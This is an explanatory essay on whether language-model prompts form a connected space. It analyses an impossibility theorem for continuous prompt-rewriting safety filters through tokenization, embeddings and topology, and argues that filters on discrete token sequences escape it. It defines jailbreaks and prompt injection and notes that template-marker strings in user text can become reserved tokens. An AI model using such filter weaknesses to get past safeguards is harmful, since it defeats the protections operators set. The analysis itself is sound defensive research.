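# Tokenizer-level filtering and the question of whether language-model prompts form a disconnected space

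## How a prompt becomes tokens and vectors

A large language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and computes a continuation. Companies that run such models often add a filter, a second program that checks each prompt first and blocks or rewrites the dangerous ones. Whether such a filter can be perfect seems to depend on whether prompts form a connected space (roughly, a space all in one piece) or a set of separate points. This is a question in topology, the branch of mathematics that studies nearness.

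The question of whether prompts form a disconnected space comes from a theorem. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the prompt space is connected, no continuous filter can make every prompt safe while leaving safe prompts unchanged. Users type finite sequences of characters, which don't seem to form a connected space, but the model computes with lists of real numbers, which can vary smoothly. The answer may therefore differ between stages of the conversion from text to vectors.

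An adversarial prompt is an input that someone has written, or found by computer search, to make a model respond in a way that violates its developer's policy. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt from a user that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider places in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and that the model follows as if it came from the user.

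### From characters to token numbers

A prompt consisting of the single word `lower` starts as five characters, and the first step that might alter them is normalisation. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, allows two spellings of é that look alike on screen: a single character, or a plain e followed by a separate accent. A normal form called NFC turns the second spelling into the first and leaves `lower` unchanged, but not every tokenizer applies it. Delta Tokenizer, a tool for speeding up tokenization, will cut a text into chunks if the model's own tokenizer either leaves the characters alone or puts them into NFC (*Delta Tokenizer*, 2026). The two spellings of é reach the model as different inputs if the tokenizer leaves them alone, but as the same input if it applies NFC. In the second case, a filter that checks the characters before normalisation would distinguish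 two prompts that become identical before they reach the model.

The next step is the tokenizer, a program that converts a character string into a sequence of tokens and back. A token is one of a finite set of text pieces, each with a number. Designers usually choose the pieces with byte-pair encoding, which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) brought into language processing. Translation models of the time typically had a fixed list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and needed a workaround for any other word. The paper took a 1994 compression technique that replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes with a single unused byte, and applied it to characters. The procedure starts with single characters plus an end-of-word mark. It counts all neighbouring pairs in a training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol,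 and repeats for as many merges as the designer chose. The final vocabulary is the starting characters plus one new symbol per merge.

Their own illustration is small enough to do by hand, and it will serve as the toy tokenizer from here on. The training text has four words: `low`, `lowest`, `newer` and `wider`. These contain ten different letters, so with the end mark (written `·`) there are eleven starting symbols. Five pairs tie for first place with two occurrences each, and Sennrich and colleagues begin with `r` and `·`. The four merge rules, in order, are:

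1. `r` + `·` → `r·`
2. `l` + `o` → `lo`
3. `lo` + `w` → `low`
4. `e` + `r·` → `er·`

Two reserved tokens, kept for control purposes, complete the vocabulary. These tokens and the numbering are additions to the 2015 example.

| Tokens | Numbers |
|---|---|
| `d`, `e`, `i`, `l`, `n`, `o`, `r`, `s`, `t`, `w` | 0 to 9 |
| `·` (end of word) | 10 |
| `r·`, `lo`, `low`, `er·` | 11 to 14 |
| marker that opens the user's turn | 15 |
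| marker that closes the user's turn | 16 |

The word `lower` does not occur in the training text. To tokenize it, one splits it into characters and applies the rules in order:

```
l  o  w  e  r  ·
l  o  w  e  r·      rule 1
lo  w  e  r·        rule 2
low  e  r·          rule 3
low  er·            rule 4
```

The result is the token sequence [13, 14]. Although `newer` does occur in the training text, it becomes a longer sequence, `n`, `e`, `w`, `er·`, because none of the four merges joins its first three letters.

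To turn numbers back into text, we look up each piece and join the pieces together. Several sequences can produce the same word. For example, [3, 5, 9, 1, 6, 10] also spells `lower`, letter by letter. The vocabulary has three ways to write the `low` part and three ways to write the `er·` part, so nine sequences spell the word. The tokenizer only ever produces [13, 14], which is called the canonical tokenization of the string.

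The toy tokenizer cannot encode `lamb` because its vocabulary lacks three of the word's letters. Current systems avoid this problem by starting from bytes, the 256 units computers use to store all text, so they can encode any string. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) reports that most current open models either use byte-level byte-pair encoding or fall back to bytes when nothing else fits.

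A language model can also work without merges. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to read one byte at a time. The conversion deleted every merge and kept 384 vocabulary entries: the 256 bytes, 35 special symbols and 93 placeholders. Sequences became about four times as long. The change doesn't affect the question of connectedness, because the input is still a sequence of items from a finite list.

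### How many prompts there are

Real vocabularies are far larger than seventeen. GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Llama 3 has 128,000 and Gemma 3 has 262,000, by the figures in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. For a worked example, take the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. Its vocabulary size is 250,624. A prompt of 100 tokens involves 100 independent choices from that list, so the number of such prompts is

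250,624¹⁰⁰ ≈ 8 × 10⁵³⁹,

a number with 540 digits. And 100 tokens is not much text. At the average of 4.35 bytes per English token that *One Byte, One Token* gives for Qwen's original tokenizer, it comes to some 435 letters and spaces.

A smaller vocabulary still allows an enormous number of prompts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the model's vocabulary size as 128K, and the exact default in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*, a configuration class for the same model, is 129,280. That is about half the size of K2-Horizon's vocabulary, but the number of possible 100-token prompts still has 512 digits.

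These figures somewhat overstate the number of prompts, because a published vocabulary size can include rows that correspond to no token. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) lists 248,320 rows for Qwen3.8, of which 248,077 are in use. For prompts of 100 tokens, the 243 unused rows inflate the count by about a tenth. The count also includes sequences with reserved tokens in odd places and sequences that no tokenizer would produce from text, such as the eight alternative token sequences for `lower`. Even without all of these, there would be far too many prompts for a computer to check one at a time.

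### The chat template and the embeddings

Before a chat model receives the user's tokens, the serving software surrounds them with a chat template, a fixed set of reserved tokens that mark who is speaking. In the toy system, the prompt becomes [15, 13, 14, 16].

The template is often a piece of text in which certain strings stand for the reserved tokens. The tokenizer looks for those strings before it splits anything else, so one that appears in the user's own text would also become a reserved token unless the software filters it out. Filtering all of them requires a full list, and it is easy to miss some. *Delta Tokenizer* counts between 21 and 1,283 such strings, depending on the tokenizer. For one small Qwen model, the tokenizer file lists 26 and a separate configuration file adds seven more.

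The model then looks up each token number in a table and replaces it with the matching row, a vector of real numbers called an embedding. Suppose the toy model's vectors have two coordinates, and its table assigns (1, 0) to `low` and (0, 1) to `er·`. The prompt `lower` becomes these two vectors in this order, with the vectors of the two markers on either side. The point halfway between the vectors for `low` and `er·`, (0.5, 0.5), is also a valid vector, but suppose that no row of the table contains it.

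In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, each vector has 6,144 coordinates, so the table holds about 1.54 billion numbers and a 100-token prompt becomes a list of 614,400 numbers. In *DeepSeek-V4*, each vector has 7,168 coordinates in the Pro version and 4,096 in the Flash version.

Saying that each token maps to one vector has recently become a simplification. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) studies three open models that also look up short runs of neighbouring tokens in large tables: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reads 48 extra rows for each token, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next reads 16 and LongCat-Flash-Lite reads 12. The values these models use at a given position therefore depend on the neighbouring tokens too. Because the values still come from a look-up, a finite number of token sequences can only lead to a finite number of results.

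### Text, token numbers or vectors

How much of this machinery stands between a person and the model depends on what the person can send.

Users ordinarily send text. The server normalises and tokenizes it, adds the template and looks up the vectors. People who run a model on their own machine usually start with text too. For example, the instructions for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Hugging Face show a request with one field for the role ("user") and one for the content, a question about the capital of France. Someone who sends `lower` as text to the toy model can only produce the token sequence [15, 13, 14, 16].

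A person who can submit token numbers directly skips the tokenizer. They can use any of the nine spellings of `lower`, as well as sequences with the markers 15 and 16 in the middle if nothing checks for them. This makes the set of possible inputs larger, but every input is still a sequence of token numbers from 0 to 16.

Sending vectors skips the look-up table as well, so any pair of numbers, including (0.5, 0.5), becomes a possible input. This requires control over the program that runs the model. Someone who has downloaded an open model's weights has that control, but a customer of a text-only service does not.

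### Solid lines and separate dots

The remaining terms come from topology. A solid line from 0 to 1 and a row of ten separate dots at positions 1 through 10 are enough to illustrate them.

A set is open if every point in it has some room on all sides that still belongs to the set. On the number line, the numbers strictly between 0 and 1 form an open set, and even 0.999 has a little room to its right. If the end point 1 is added, the set is no longer open, because 1 has no room on its right. A set is closed if everything outside it forms an open set or, equivalently, if it contains every point that its members come arbitrarily close to. The set of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is not closed, because 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on get arbitrarily close to 1, which is not in the set. With both end points included, the set is closed. A set can also be both open and closed, or neither.

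A function is continuous if a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output. Bhatt and colleagues informally describe a continuous prompt-rewriting filter as one that gives similar prompts similar rewrites. Formally, a function is continuous if, for every open set of outputs, the inputs that map into it also form an open set.

A space is connected if we cannot split it into two non-empty open parts. Openness depends only on points within the space, so the ends of the solid line don't prevent a part from being open. If we split the line at 0.5, the point 0.5 must belong to one of the two parts. That part is not open, because the other part contains points as close to 0.5 as we like. Every other way of dividing the line into two non-empty parts also leaves at least one part that is not open, so the line is connected.

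Dot 3 is the only dot within half a step of itself, so it forms an open set on its own. The same is true of every other dot, so any collection of dots is open. The dots outside any collection also form a collection, so every collection is closed as well. A space in which every point is isolated like this is called discrete. Every function on the dots is continuous, because moving less than one step from a dot reaches no other dot. A filter that passes dots 1 to 5 and blocks dots 6 to 10 is therefore continuous. A similar filter on the solid line, which passes points below 0.5 and blocks the rest, jumps at 0.5 and is not continuous.

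Token sequences behave like the dots. If we measure the distance between two sequences by the number of tokens we must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, different sequences are at least one edit apart. If the model has a maximum prompt length, the number of possible prompts is finite, so there is a smallest distance between different prompts under any other measure too, including the distance between their embeddings. For the largest *K2-Horizon* model, training extended the maximum length to 512,000 tokens. The number of possible prompts then has about 2.8 million digits, but it is still finite. Character strings of limited length are discrete for the same reason.

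Lists of vectors behave like the solid line, because a straight path joins any two lists of the same length. For example, one can move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) in steps as small as one likes. For a prompt of 100 tokens in the K2-Horizon model, the space of vectors is therefore connected. It has 614,400 dimensions, and the 8 × 10⁵³⁹ token sequences are isolated points in it. The proof by Bhatt and colleagues requires the safe prompts to form a set that is open but not closed, and no such set exists in a space made up only of isolated points.

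## The impossibility theorem that assumes a connected prompt space

In April 2026, Bhatt and colleagues published a theorem about programs that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it.

The prompt space X is a set of prompts together with a notion of nearness. The theorem requires X to be connected and Hausdorff, which means that any two different points lie in open sets that don't overlap. Lines, vector spaces and rows of separate dots are all Hausdorff. The harm score f gives each prompt a number for how far the model's response departs from policy, and the theorem assumes that f is continuous. Prompts that score below the threshold τ are safe, those that score above it are unsafe, and those that score exactly τ form the boundary. The wrapper defense D takes any prompt in X and returns a prompt in X, possibly the same one.

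A designer might want D to have three properties:

- **Continuity:** prompts that are close together get rewrites that are close together.
- **Utility preservation:** D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
- **Completeness:** f(D(x)) < τ for every x in X.

If X contains at least one safe and at least one unsafe prompt, no D has all three properties. Utility preservation is stricter than it sounds, since even a D that corrected a spelling mistake in a safe prompt would violate it.

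### The proof in five steps

The proof assumes that D is continuous and utility-preserving, and shows that D leaves at least one boundary prompt unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues call this boundary fixation.

1. The prompts that D leaves unchanged form a closed set. To see why, suppose D moves x to a different point. The Hausdorff condition provides two open sets that don't overlap, one around x and one around D(x). Because D is continuous, it sends all points close enough to x into the set around D(x), so it moves those points too. The prompts that D moves therefore form an open set, and the remaining prompts form a closed one.
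2. Utility preservation puts every safe prompt in this closed set. Because the set is closed, D also leaves unchanged any prompt that safe prompts come arbitrarily close to.
3. The safe prompts form an open set, because f is continuous. If they also formed a closed set, the safe prompts and all the others would be two non-empty open parts of X. A connected space has no such split, so the set of safe prompts is not closed. **This is the only step that uses connectedness.**
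4. There is therefore a prompt z that is not safe, although safe prompts come arbitrarily close to it. Its score is at least τ because it isn't safe. Its score is also at most τ, because f is continuous and prompts arbitrarily close to z score below τ. So f(z) = τ.
5. By step 2, D(z) = z. The score after the defense is still τ, which is not below τ, so D is not complete.

The paper's companion website also gives a shorter argument. A defense with all three properties would leave every safe prompt unchanged and send every other prompt into the safe set. Such a map is a retraction, and the image of a continuous retraction on a Hausdorff space is closed. But the safe set is also open, and in a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The longer argument uses connectedness at the same step.

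For example, let X be the interval from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The safe prompts are the numbers below 0.5. D must leave 0.4, 0.49, 0.499 and so on unchanged, and these numbers get arbitrarily close to 0.5. Because D is continuous, D(0.5) must equal 0.5, which has a score of exactly τ.

D can fail at 0.5 and nowhere else. Suppose it leaves every number up to and including 0.5 unchanged and sends each larger x to 1 − x. This D is continuous, preserves utility, and makes every unsafe prompt safe. For example, it sends 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.51 to 0.49.

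Bhatt and colleagues concede that if a response with a score of τ is benign, a failure at that boundary is harmless in practice, even though their theorem is true. They advise choosing τ with this in mind. If real harm started at a score of 0.7, for example, the designer could set τ to 0.5, but D might then rewrite some harmless prompts with scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

The proofs were also checked with Lean 4, a program that verifies each logical step, so an error in the derivation is very unlikely. But Lean only checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, one of which is that real prompts form a connected space.

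### What happens without each assumption

The paper gives a counterexample for each of three assumptions. In each case the other two hold and the defense makes every prompt safe.

- **Without connectedness:** X consists of two isolated points, 0 and 1, with f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and τ = 0.5. The defense sends both points to 0. It leaves the safe point unchanged, its output is always safe, and it is continuous because every function on isolated points is.
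- **Without continuity:** X is the interval from 0 to 1 again, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The defense leaves x unchanged below 0.5 and sends everything else to 0. At 0.5 its output jumps from almost 0.5 down to 0.
- **Without utility preservation:** The defense replaces every prompt with the same safe prompt. This is continuous and complete, but the user's request is lost.

The two-point space is the relevant case for text prompts. Step 3 of the proof fails there, and no prompt lies on the boundary, so D has no prompt with a score of τ to leave unchanged. The same construction works for any number of isolated points. D leaves the safe ones unchanged and sends all the unsafe ones to a fixed safe prompt.

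In the paper's two-point example, the defense is continuous. The companion website's page *Limitations & Counter-examples* gets this slightly wrong, saying that a disconnected space lets a defense map a safe island and an unsafe island onto each other "discontinuously". This matters because a defense on a discrete space can keep both continuity and utility preservation.

### Two stronger results

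A single prompt at the threshold is a small failure, so the paper adds two results about the prompts around it. Both need a distance between prompts, written dist(x, z), and limits on how abruptly the harm score f and the defense D can change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two inputs. L is this constant for f, and K is the constant for D.

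The first result is that, for every prompt x and the unchanged boundary prompt z,

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK·dist(x, z).

Since D maps z to itself and stretches distances by at most a factor of K, D(x) is within K·dist(x, z) of z. The harm score changes by at most L per unit of distance, so the score of D(x) differs from τ, the score of z, by at most LK·dist(x, z).

In the interval example with the reflecting defense, L and K are both 1. The prompt 0.6 is 0.1 away from z = 0.5, so its score after the defense can't be lower than 0.4, and the defense sends it to exactly 0.4. The result limits how far below the threshold D can push a nearby prompt, but it doesn't prevent D from making that prompt safe. This limit is a problem only if responses slightly below τ are harmful.

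The second result concerns prompts that stay above τ and uses another constant. Let ℓ be the largest change in harm score per unit of distance between any prompt that D moves and its rewrite. ℓ is never larger than L, and it can be much smaller if D moves prompts in directions in which the harm score changes slowly.

How far can D move a prompt x? The rewrite is at most K·dist(x, z) from z, and x itself is dist(x, z) from z, so the distance between them is at most (K + 1)·dist(x, z). The defense can therefore lower the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)·dist(x, z). Any prompt with

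f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1)·dist(x, z)

is still unsafe afterwards. Such prompts exist if the harm score climbs steeply enough at z. If G is the slope of f at z in its steepest direction, the condition is

G > ℓ(K + 1).

The prompts that satisfy the inequality then form a non-empty open set, which the paper calls the persistent unsafe region. This region has positive measure, meaning that its volume is greater than zero.

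For example, let τ = 0.5, G = 5, ℓ = 1 and K = 1. A prompt 0.05 away from z in the steepest direction has a score of about 0.75. D can move it by at most 0.1, which can lower its score by at most 0.1, so the prompt still scores about 0.65 or more.

The steepness condition is hard to meet. A utility-preserving defense keeps safe prompts at their original distances from each other, so K can't be less than 1 and G must be more than twice ℓ. In the interval example, the harm score changes by exactly 1 per unit of distance in every direction, so G is 1. For any defense that moves at least one prompt, ℓ is also 1, so the condition fails for all of them. The authors acknowledge that the persistent region is always empty when ℓ = L, and point out that a designer can escape the result with a more abrupt defense. With G = 5 and ℓ = 1, the theorem no longer rules out success once K reaches 4, provided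 that the new defense doesn't also change ℓ.

Both results use connectedness only to show that there is an unchanged prompt z with a score of τ. The rest of each proof is arithmetic with distances. On a space of isolated points, such a prompt may not exist.

The paper extends the argument to conversations, randomized defenses and chains of tools, still assuming a connected space in all three cases. In a conversation, the theorem applies separately at every turn. For a defense that chooses its rewrite at random, the proof uses the average harm score of the rewrites. If that average varies continuously with the prompt and equals f on the safe prompts, it equals τ at some boundary prompt. This result may not hold for a defense whose probability of rejection changes discontinuously.

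The result for chains of tools is harder to interpret as a problem for the defender. If each of ten tools can double distances, the whole chain can multiply them by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A larger constant makes the lower bound τ − LK·dist(x, z) smaller, so the theorem restricts a long chain less than a short one. The paper instead concludes that longer chains have a wider band of failure.

### The grid experiments

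To compare the theory with real models, the paper rates each prompt on how indirectly it asks for unsafe content and how strongly it appeals to authority or permission. These two ratings form the axes of a 25 × 25 grid, and each cell that contains at least one tested prompt has a harm score.

The three models the group mapped this way differ a great deal. Llama-3-8B had an average harm score of 0.93, and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 0.73 over a much more rugged surface. GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50. With τ = 0.50 it has no unsafe prompts on the grid, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The paper presents nine qualitative predictions as consistent with the measurements, although, according to its own table, nobody directly tested the one about chains of tools.

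One version of the paper also estimates the constants of the steepness condition for Llama-3-8B: G ≈ 5 and ℓ ≈ 1, with K set to 1. Since 5 is greater than 2, a persistent unsafe region should exist. But the estimate of ℓ assumes a defense that moves each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one. Such a defense leaves nothing above the threshold, so it can't have a persistent unsafe region. The error seems to lie in ℓ, because near z the shortest way back to the safe region is about as steep as the slope at z, which makes ℓ at least as large as G.

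A more direct test applied two defenses to gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Of the grid's 625 cells, 82 (about 13%) contained data. The first defense was the identity, which leaves every prompt unchanged. The theory predicted that 66 cells would remain unsafe, and 66 did.

This test could not have failed, because the identity leaves every prompt unchanged. It lowers no score, so ℓ is 0, and the condition for a persistently unsafe prompt reduces to f(x) > τ, which is the definition of an unsafe prompt. The predicted and observed counts are therefore both the number of cells that scored above τ before the defense.

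The second defense was smooth, meaning that its effect changes gradually across the grid. The theory predicted 3 persistently unsafe cells, while 68 were unsafe after the defense. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary for a prompt to stay unsafe. But the condition accounts for at most 3 of the 68 failures, and the rest could reflect a weak defense.

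The grid is also not a prompt space in any sense used so far. Two prompts with no words in common can share a cell if they have similar ratings. A step to the next cell does not correspond to any particular edit of the text or movement of the embeddings. Moving a prompt from one cell to another, as a defense might, does not determine which text the model should then receive. The 82 filled cells are isolated points, and they become part of a connected space only when someone fills the gaps between them with a continuous surface.

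### The case for treating prompts as connected

The main argument for the theorem's assumptions is that real defenses are continuous. *Formal Framework*, another page of the companion website, presents continuity as a very mild requirement. It describes production systems as "effectively continuous on the relevant subspace" and lists three typical components: a learned classifier with a continuous output, a rewrite based on embeddings, and "a tokenizer that varies continuously on edits of the input".

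The phrase about the tokenizer can mean two things. In the topological sense, every tokenizer is continuous because its inputs are isolated character strings. A blocklist is continuous for the same reason, so continuity doesn't limit what a defense can do. The phrase could also mean that a small edit to the text changes the tokens only slightly. That is often true, but a small edit can also undo several merges at once. In the toy tokenizer, `lower` becomes [13, 14]. Adding an `s` separates the `r` from the end-of-word mark, so two of the merges no longer apply and `lowers` becomes [13, 1, 6, 7, 10]. On either reading, the tokenizer's outputs are separate sequences with nothing in between.

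Classifiers and embedding-based rewrites are better examples of continuous defenses, because they compute with vectors and may well be continuous functions of them. But a defense that uses a continuous classifier score can still be discontinuous. If it blocks every prompt that scores above 0.9, its behaviour jumps at that threshold. *Formal Framework* lists deterministic classifiers among the defenses the theorem doesn't cover. Even a defense that is continuous on the whole vector space falls under the theorem only if X is that whole space. If X contains only the vectors that token sequences produce, it is a set of isolated points and so is not connected.

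*From Discrete to Continuous*, also on the website, offers a second defense of the theorem. It notes that any finite table of test scores fits some continuous function on a connected space, and claims that a benchmark with one safe and one unsafe prompt is therefore enough for the theorem to apply. This argument assumes that the space is connected. The description of the accompanying code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, also claims impossibility for "discrete token spaces", based on a separate result for finite sets that replaces continuity with a different condition.

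Published reactions to the theorem have so far been brief and haven't focused on connectedness. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) cites the theorem with approval, as a companion to a constraint that the paper derives for embeddings, where a connected space is a natural assumption. In the steepness condition, however, the paper wrongly treats K as a constant of the model and G as a constant of the defense. K belongs to the defense, and G is the slope of the harm score.

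### Defenses outside the theorem

Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't apply to safety training or changes to the model's architecture, because these alter the model and not the prompt. They also exclude output filters, human review, systems that adjust the threshold to each prompt, and combinations of defenses that don't amount to a single continuous rewrite. HOL, a company with a monitoring product for AI agents, describes the same limits in its guide *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* and stresses that the theorem doesn't prove that every security layer must fail.

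Two further exceptions apply directly to character and token filters. The first is discontinuous defenses such as blocklists and keyword filters, which can be complete according to *Limitations & Counter-examples*. The second is systems that can reject a prompt, because the theorem requires D to return a prompt in X, and a refusal to run the model is not a prompt.

Suppose a filter rejects every input that contains the toy system's reserved token 15. This filter is continuous on the space of token sequences, but that space isn't connected. If we model rejection as rewriting the input to a fixed safe prompt, the filter leaves accepted prompts unchanged and fits the two-point counterexample. It is complete in the theorem's sense only if every prompt without token 15 is safe, and utility-preserving only if every prompt with token 15 is unsafe. Neither condition depends on the topology of the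 prompt space.

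## What remains of the theorem on a finite set of token sequences

Suppose the model behind the toy tokenizer accepts at most four tokens. With 17 token numbers, there is one empty sequence, 17 sequences of one token, 289 of two, 4,913 of three and 83,521 of four, for a total of 88,741 possible prompts. A real model has far more, but any maximum length makes the number finite, and the theorem doesn't apply to a finite prompt space.

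### Finite sets and continuous functions

A finite set of prompts is discrete under any measure of distance, including the distance between embeddings, because there is always a smallest distance between different prompts. If two tokens shared a vector, the model would treat them identically, and the set would have fewer points.

Topology also allows notions of nearness that don't come from distances, and some of them make a finite set connected. For example, a space of two prompts, a and b, is connected if its only open sets are the empty set, {a}, and the whole space. It can't be split into two non-empty open parts because {b} isn't open. But this space isn't Hausdorff, and *The Five-Step Boundary Proof*, a page of the companion website, acknowledges that the proof fails without the Hausdorff condition.

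The harm score f causes a more basic problem for any such attempt, because a continuous f on a finite connected space must give every prompt the same score. Suppose f took two different values. Since it takes only finitely many values, there is a number t between those two that no prompt scores. The prompts that score below t and those that score above t would then be two non-empty open sets that together make up the space, which contradicts connectedness. The space therefore can't contain both a safe and an unsafe prompt, so no notion of nearness on a finite set satisfies all the assumptions of the theorem.

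The defense from the two-point counterexample works here too. A designer picks one safe prompt s, such as a request to reply that the system can't help, and defines

D(x) = x if f(x) < τ, and D(x) = s otherwise.

This replacement filter is utility-preserving and complete, and it is continuous because every function on a discrete space is.

### Clipping a row of eleven points

Arguably, continuity means very little on isolated points, and designers want a filter that treats similar prompts similarly. The Lipschitz constant K measures this better than continuity does. On a finite set K is always finite, but it can be very large. The following example shows that a perfect filter can have K = 1, which means that its outputs for two prompts are never farther apart than the prompts themselves.

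Let X be the points 0, 1, 2, …, 10, with f(i) = i/10 and τ = 0.55. Points 0 to 5 are safe and points 6 to 10 are unsafe. The filter

D(i) = min(i, 5)

returns i or 5, whichever is smaller. It leaves 0 to 5 unchanged and moves every larger point to 5, which scores 0.5. No output reaches the threshold, so D is complete. Two points that D leaves alone keep their distance, and any other pair ends up closer together. For example, 3 and 8 start five steps apart and end two steps apart.

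Now let X be the whole interval from 0 to 10, with f(x) = x/10 and the same τ. The number 5.2 is now a prompt, and it is safe, so D may no longer move it to 5. To leave every safe number unchanged, the filter has to clip at 5.5 instead of 5:

D(x) = min(x, 5.5).

The filter leaves 5.5 in place, with a score of exactly τ, and moves all larger numbers to 5.5, so it fails on the whole upper part of the interval. Other filters, such as the reflecting defense of the previous section, could do better there, but by the theorem every continuous, utility-preserving filter fails at 5.5.

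The theorem's conclusion can fail on the row of points even when a point scores exactly τ. If we set τ to 0.5, point 5 lies on the boundary, and the filter min(i, 4) still moves it to 4. On the interval, continuity prevents this because there are safe numbers arbitrarily close to the boundary point, whereas in the row the nearest safe point is a full step away.

The example is convenient because all the unsafe points are at the same end of the row. Suppose instead that 5 is the only unsafe point. D must then leave 4 and 6 unchanged and send 5 to a safe point. Any safe point is at least two steps from either 4 or 6, although 5 is one step from both, so K is at least 2. Sending 5 to 4 gives K = 2, while sending it to 0 gives K = 6. A perfect filter still exists, but how far apart it must send neighbouring prompts depends on how the safe and unsafe prompts are mixed.

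### The discrete dilemma

Bhatt and colleagues anticipated the objection that real prompts are discrete, and they have two replies. One is a separate theorem for finite sets, the discrete defense dilemma, which replaces continuity with injectivity. A function is injective if different inputs always get different outputs. Suppose that X contains safe and unsafe prompts and that D is utility-preserving. Then:

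- If D is complete, it is not injective.
- If D is injective, every prompt that scored at least τ before the defense still scores at least τ after it.

Both parts follow from the same argument. If a prompt u is unsafe but D(u) is safe, then D(D(u)) = D(u), because D leaves safe prompts unchanged. So D has the same output for u and D(u). These are different prompts, since only one of them is safe, so D is not injective. The first part follows because a complete D maps at least one unsafe prompt to a safe one, and the second because an injective D can't map any unsafe prompt to a safe one.

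In the row of eleven points, the clipping filter sends both 5 and 6 to 5. The argument is correct whether or not X is finite.

The dilemma on finite sets reaches a different conclusion from the continuous theorem. The theorem shows that a continuous, utility-preserving D on a connected space must fail to make some prompt safe. On a finite set, a complete, utility-preserving D must give two prompts the same rewrite, which it can do while making every prompt safe. *Discrete Impossibility*, the website's page on this result, nevertheless describes the dilemma as proving "the same impossibility on finite sets" and as a sanity check on the continuous theorem. The dilemma would count as an impossibility only if designers had a reason to want D to be injective.

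They seem to have little reason to. A service that answers a thousand dangerous requests with the same refusal merges them on purpose. The paper accepts this, calling the merging "the *mechanism* by which it operates" and not a failure of the defense. The merging also doesn't harm anyone who sends the safe prompt s themselves, because they get the same answer as they would without a filter. The designer can also choose an s that users are very unlikely to send, so that hardly any honest request shares its output with an attack.

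The merging loses some information. As Bhatt and colleagues point out, the model receives the same input whether the original prompt was harmless or an attack, so any audit or attack detection has to happen before D rewrites the prompt. In a long conversation, for example, the model can't become more cautious after three blocked attempts if it receives only harmless text. This loss matters for system design but is easy to handle. The operator can store each original prompt x with its rewrite D(x) and send only the rewrite to the model. Different prompts give different stored pairs, so the operator loses no information. If the model needs information about earlier attacks, the software can supply it.

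*Discrete Impossibility* adds a corollary about capacity. If an attacker has A possible inputs and the defense maps them to C outputs, where C is smaller than A, then at least two inputs must share an output. The paper treats this as the defense running out of capacity. But the replacement filter maps all attacks to one output and is still complete. A defense with too few outputs can't distinguish every attack, but it can block attacks without distinguishing them.

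*Meta-Theorem*, also on the website, makes the stronger claim that on finite sets, too, some prompt that isn't safe passes through unchanged. Its general argument is that a utility-preserving D leaves all the safe prompts unchanged, so if the unchanged prompts are not exactly the safe ones, they include at least one that isn't safe. This is true, but the premise that the two sets differ already contains the conclusion. Topology proves that premise on a connected space. On a finite set, the page relies on a counting argument, and the clipping filter is a counterexample because it leaves exactly the safe points, 0 to 5, unchanged.

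The claim would still fail if the filter had to be injective. For example, a filter could leave 0 to 5 unchanged, move each of 6, 7, 8 and 9 up by one, and send 10 to 6. This filter is injective and leaves no unsafe point unchanged, but it is useless as a defense because it sends every unsafe point to another unsafe point.

### Filling the gaps between prompts

The paper's other reply is that, although the data are discrete, the theorem still applies to a continuous model of them. This reply relies on the Tietze extension theorem, which states that a continuous real-valued function on a closed subset of a normal space can be extended continuously to the whole space. Every space with a distance is normal, and a finite set of tested prompts is closed in any such space, so some continuous harm score always agrees with the test results.

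*From Discrete to Continuous* illustrates this with four prompts that score 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold τ of 0.50. If we place the prompts on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and join their scores with straight segments, the score reaches 0.50 at about position 1.43. Another continuous curve through the same scores might cross the threshold elsewhere, and perhaps several times, but it must cross at least once between the second prompt and the third. Any continuous, utility-preserving defense on the line therefore leaves at least one point with a score of exactly τ unchanged.

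The impossibility in *Continuous Relaxation (Tietze Bridge)* depends on filling the gaps between prompts, although, as the paper concludes, it doesn't depend on which curve fills them. If X contains only the four prompts, a defense can succeed by sending the two unsafe ones to the first safe one. The paper calls the impossibility "a property of the data", but the scores are the same with or without the curve, so the impossibility must come from adding the curve.

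The theorem guarantees that the defense fails somewhere in the vector space, but not necessarily at a prompt that anyone can type. The point at 1.43 that the defense fails to fix is not one of the four prompts. In a model's vector space, the corresponding point may be a list of vectors that no token sequence produces.

The reply also relies on a very demanding form of utility preservation. In the formal statement, which was checked in Lean, the defense must leave unchanged every point x in the connected space with a score below τ, including those between the prompts. A designer has no reason to care about the points between prompts if no user can send them.

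Take a model with only two tokens, whose vectors are the numbers 0 and 1, and consider prompts of one token. Let f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, so that token 0 is safe and token 1 is unsafe. Define D on the whole interval from 0 to 1 as follows:

- D(x) = x for x up to 0.4
- D(x) = ⅔(1 − x) for x from 0.4 to 1

Both formulas give 0.4 at x = 0.4, so D is continuous. The output then falls linearly to 0 at x = 1. Because the output never exceeds 0.4, D maps every point of the interval to a safe point. D also never increases the distance between two points. It leaves token 0 unchanged and replaces token 1 with token 0.

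This doesn't contradict the theorem, because D is not utility-preserving on the whole interval. It changes the safe points strictly between 0.4 and 0.5; for example, it sends 0.45 to about 0.37. But no token lies in that range, so D has all three properties for every prompt a user can send.

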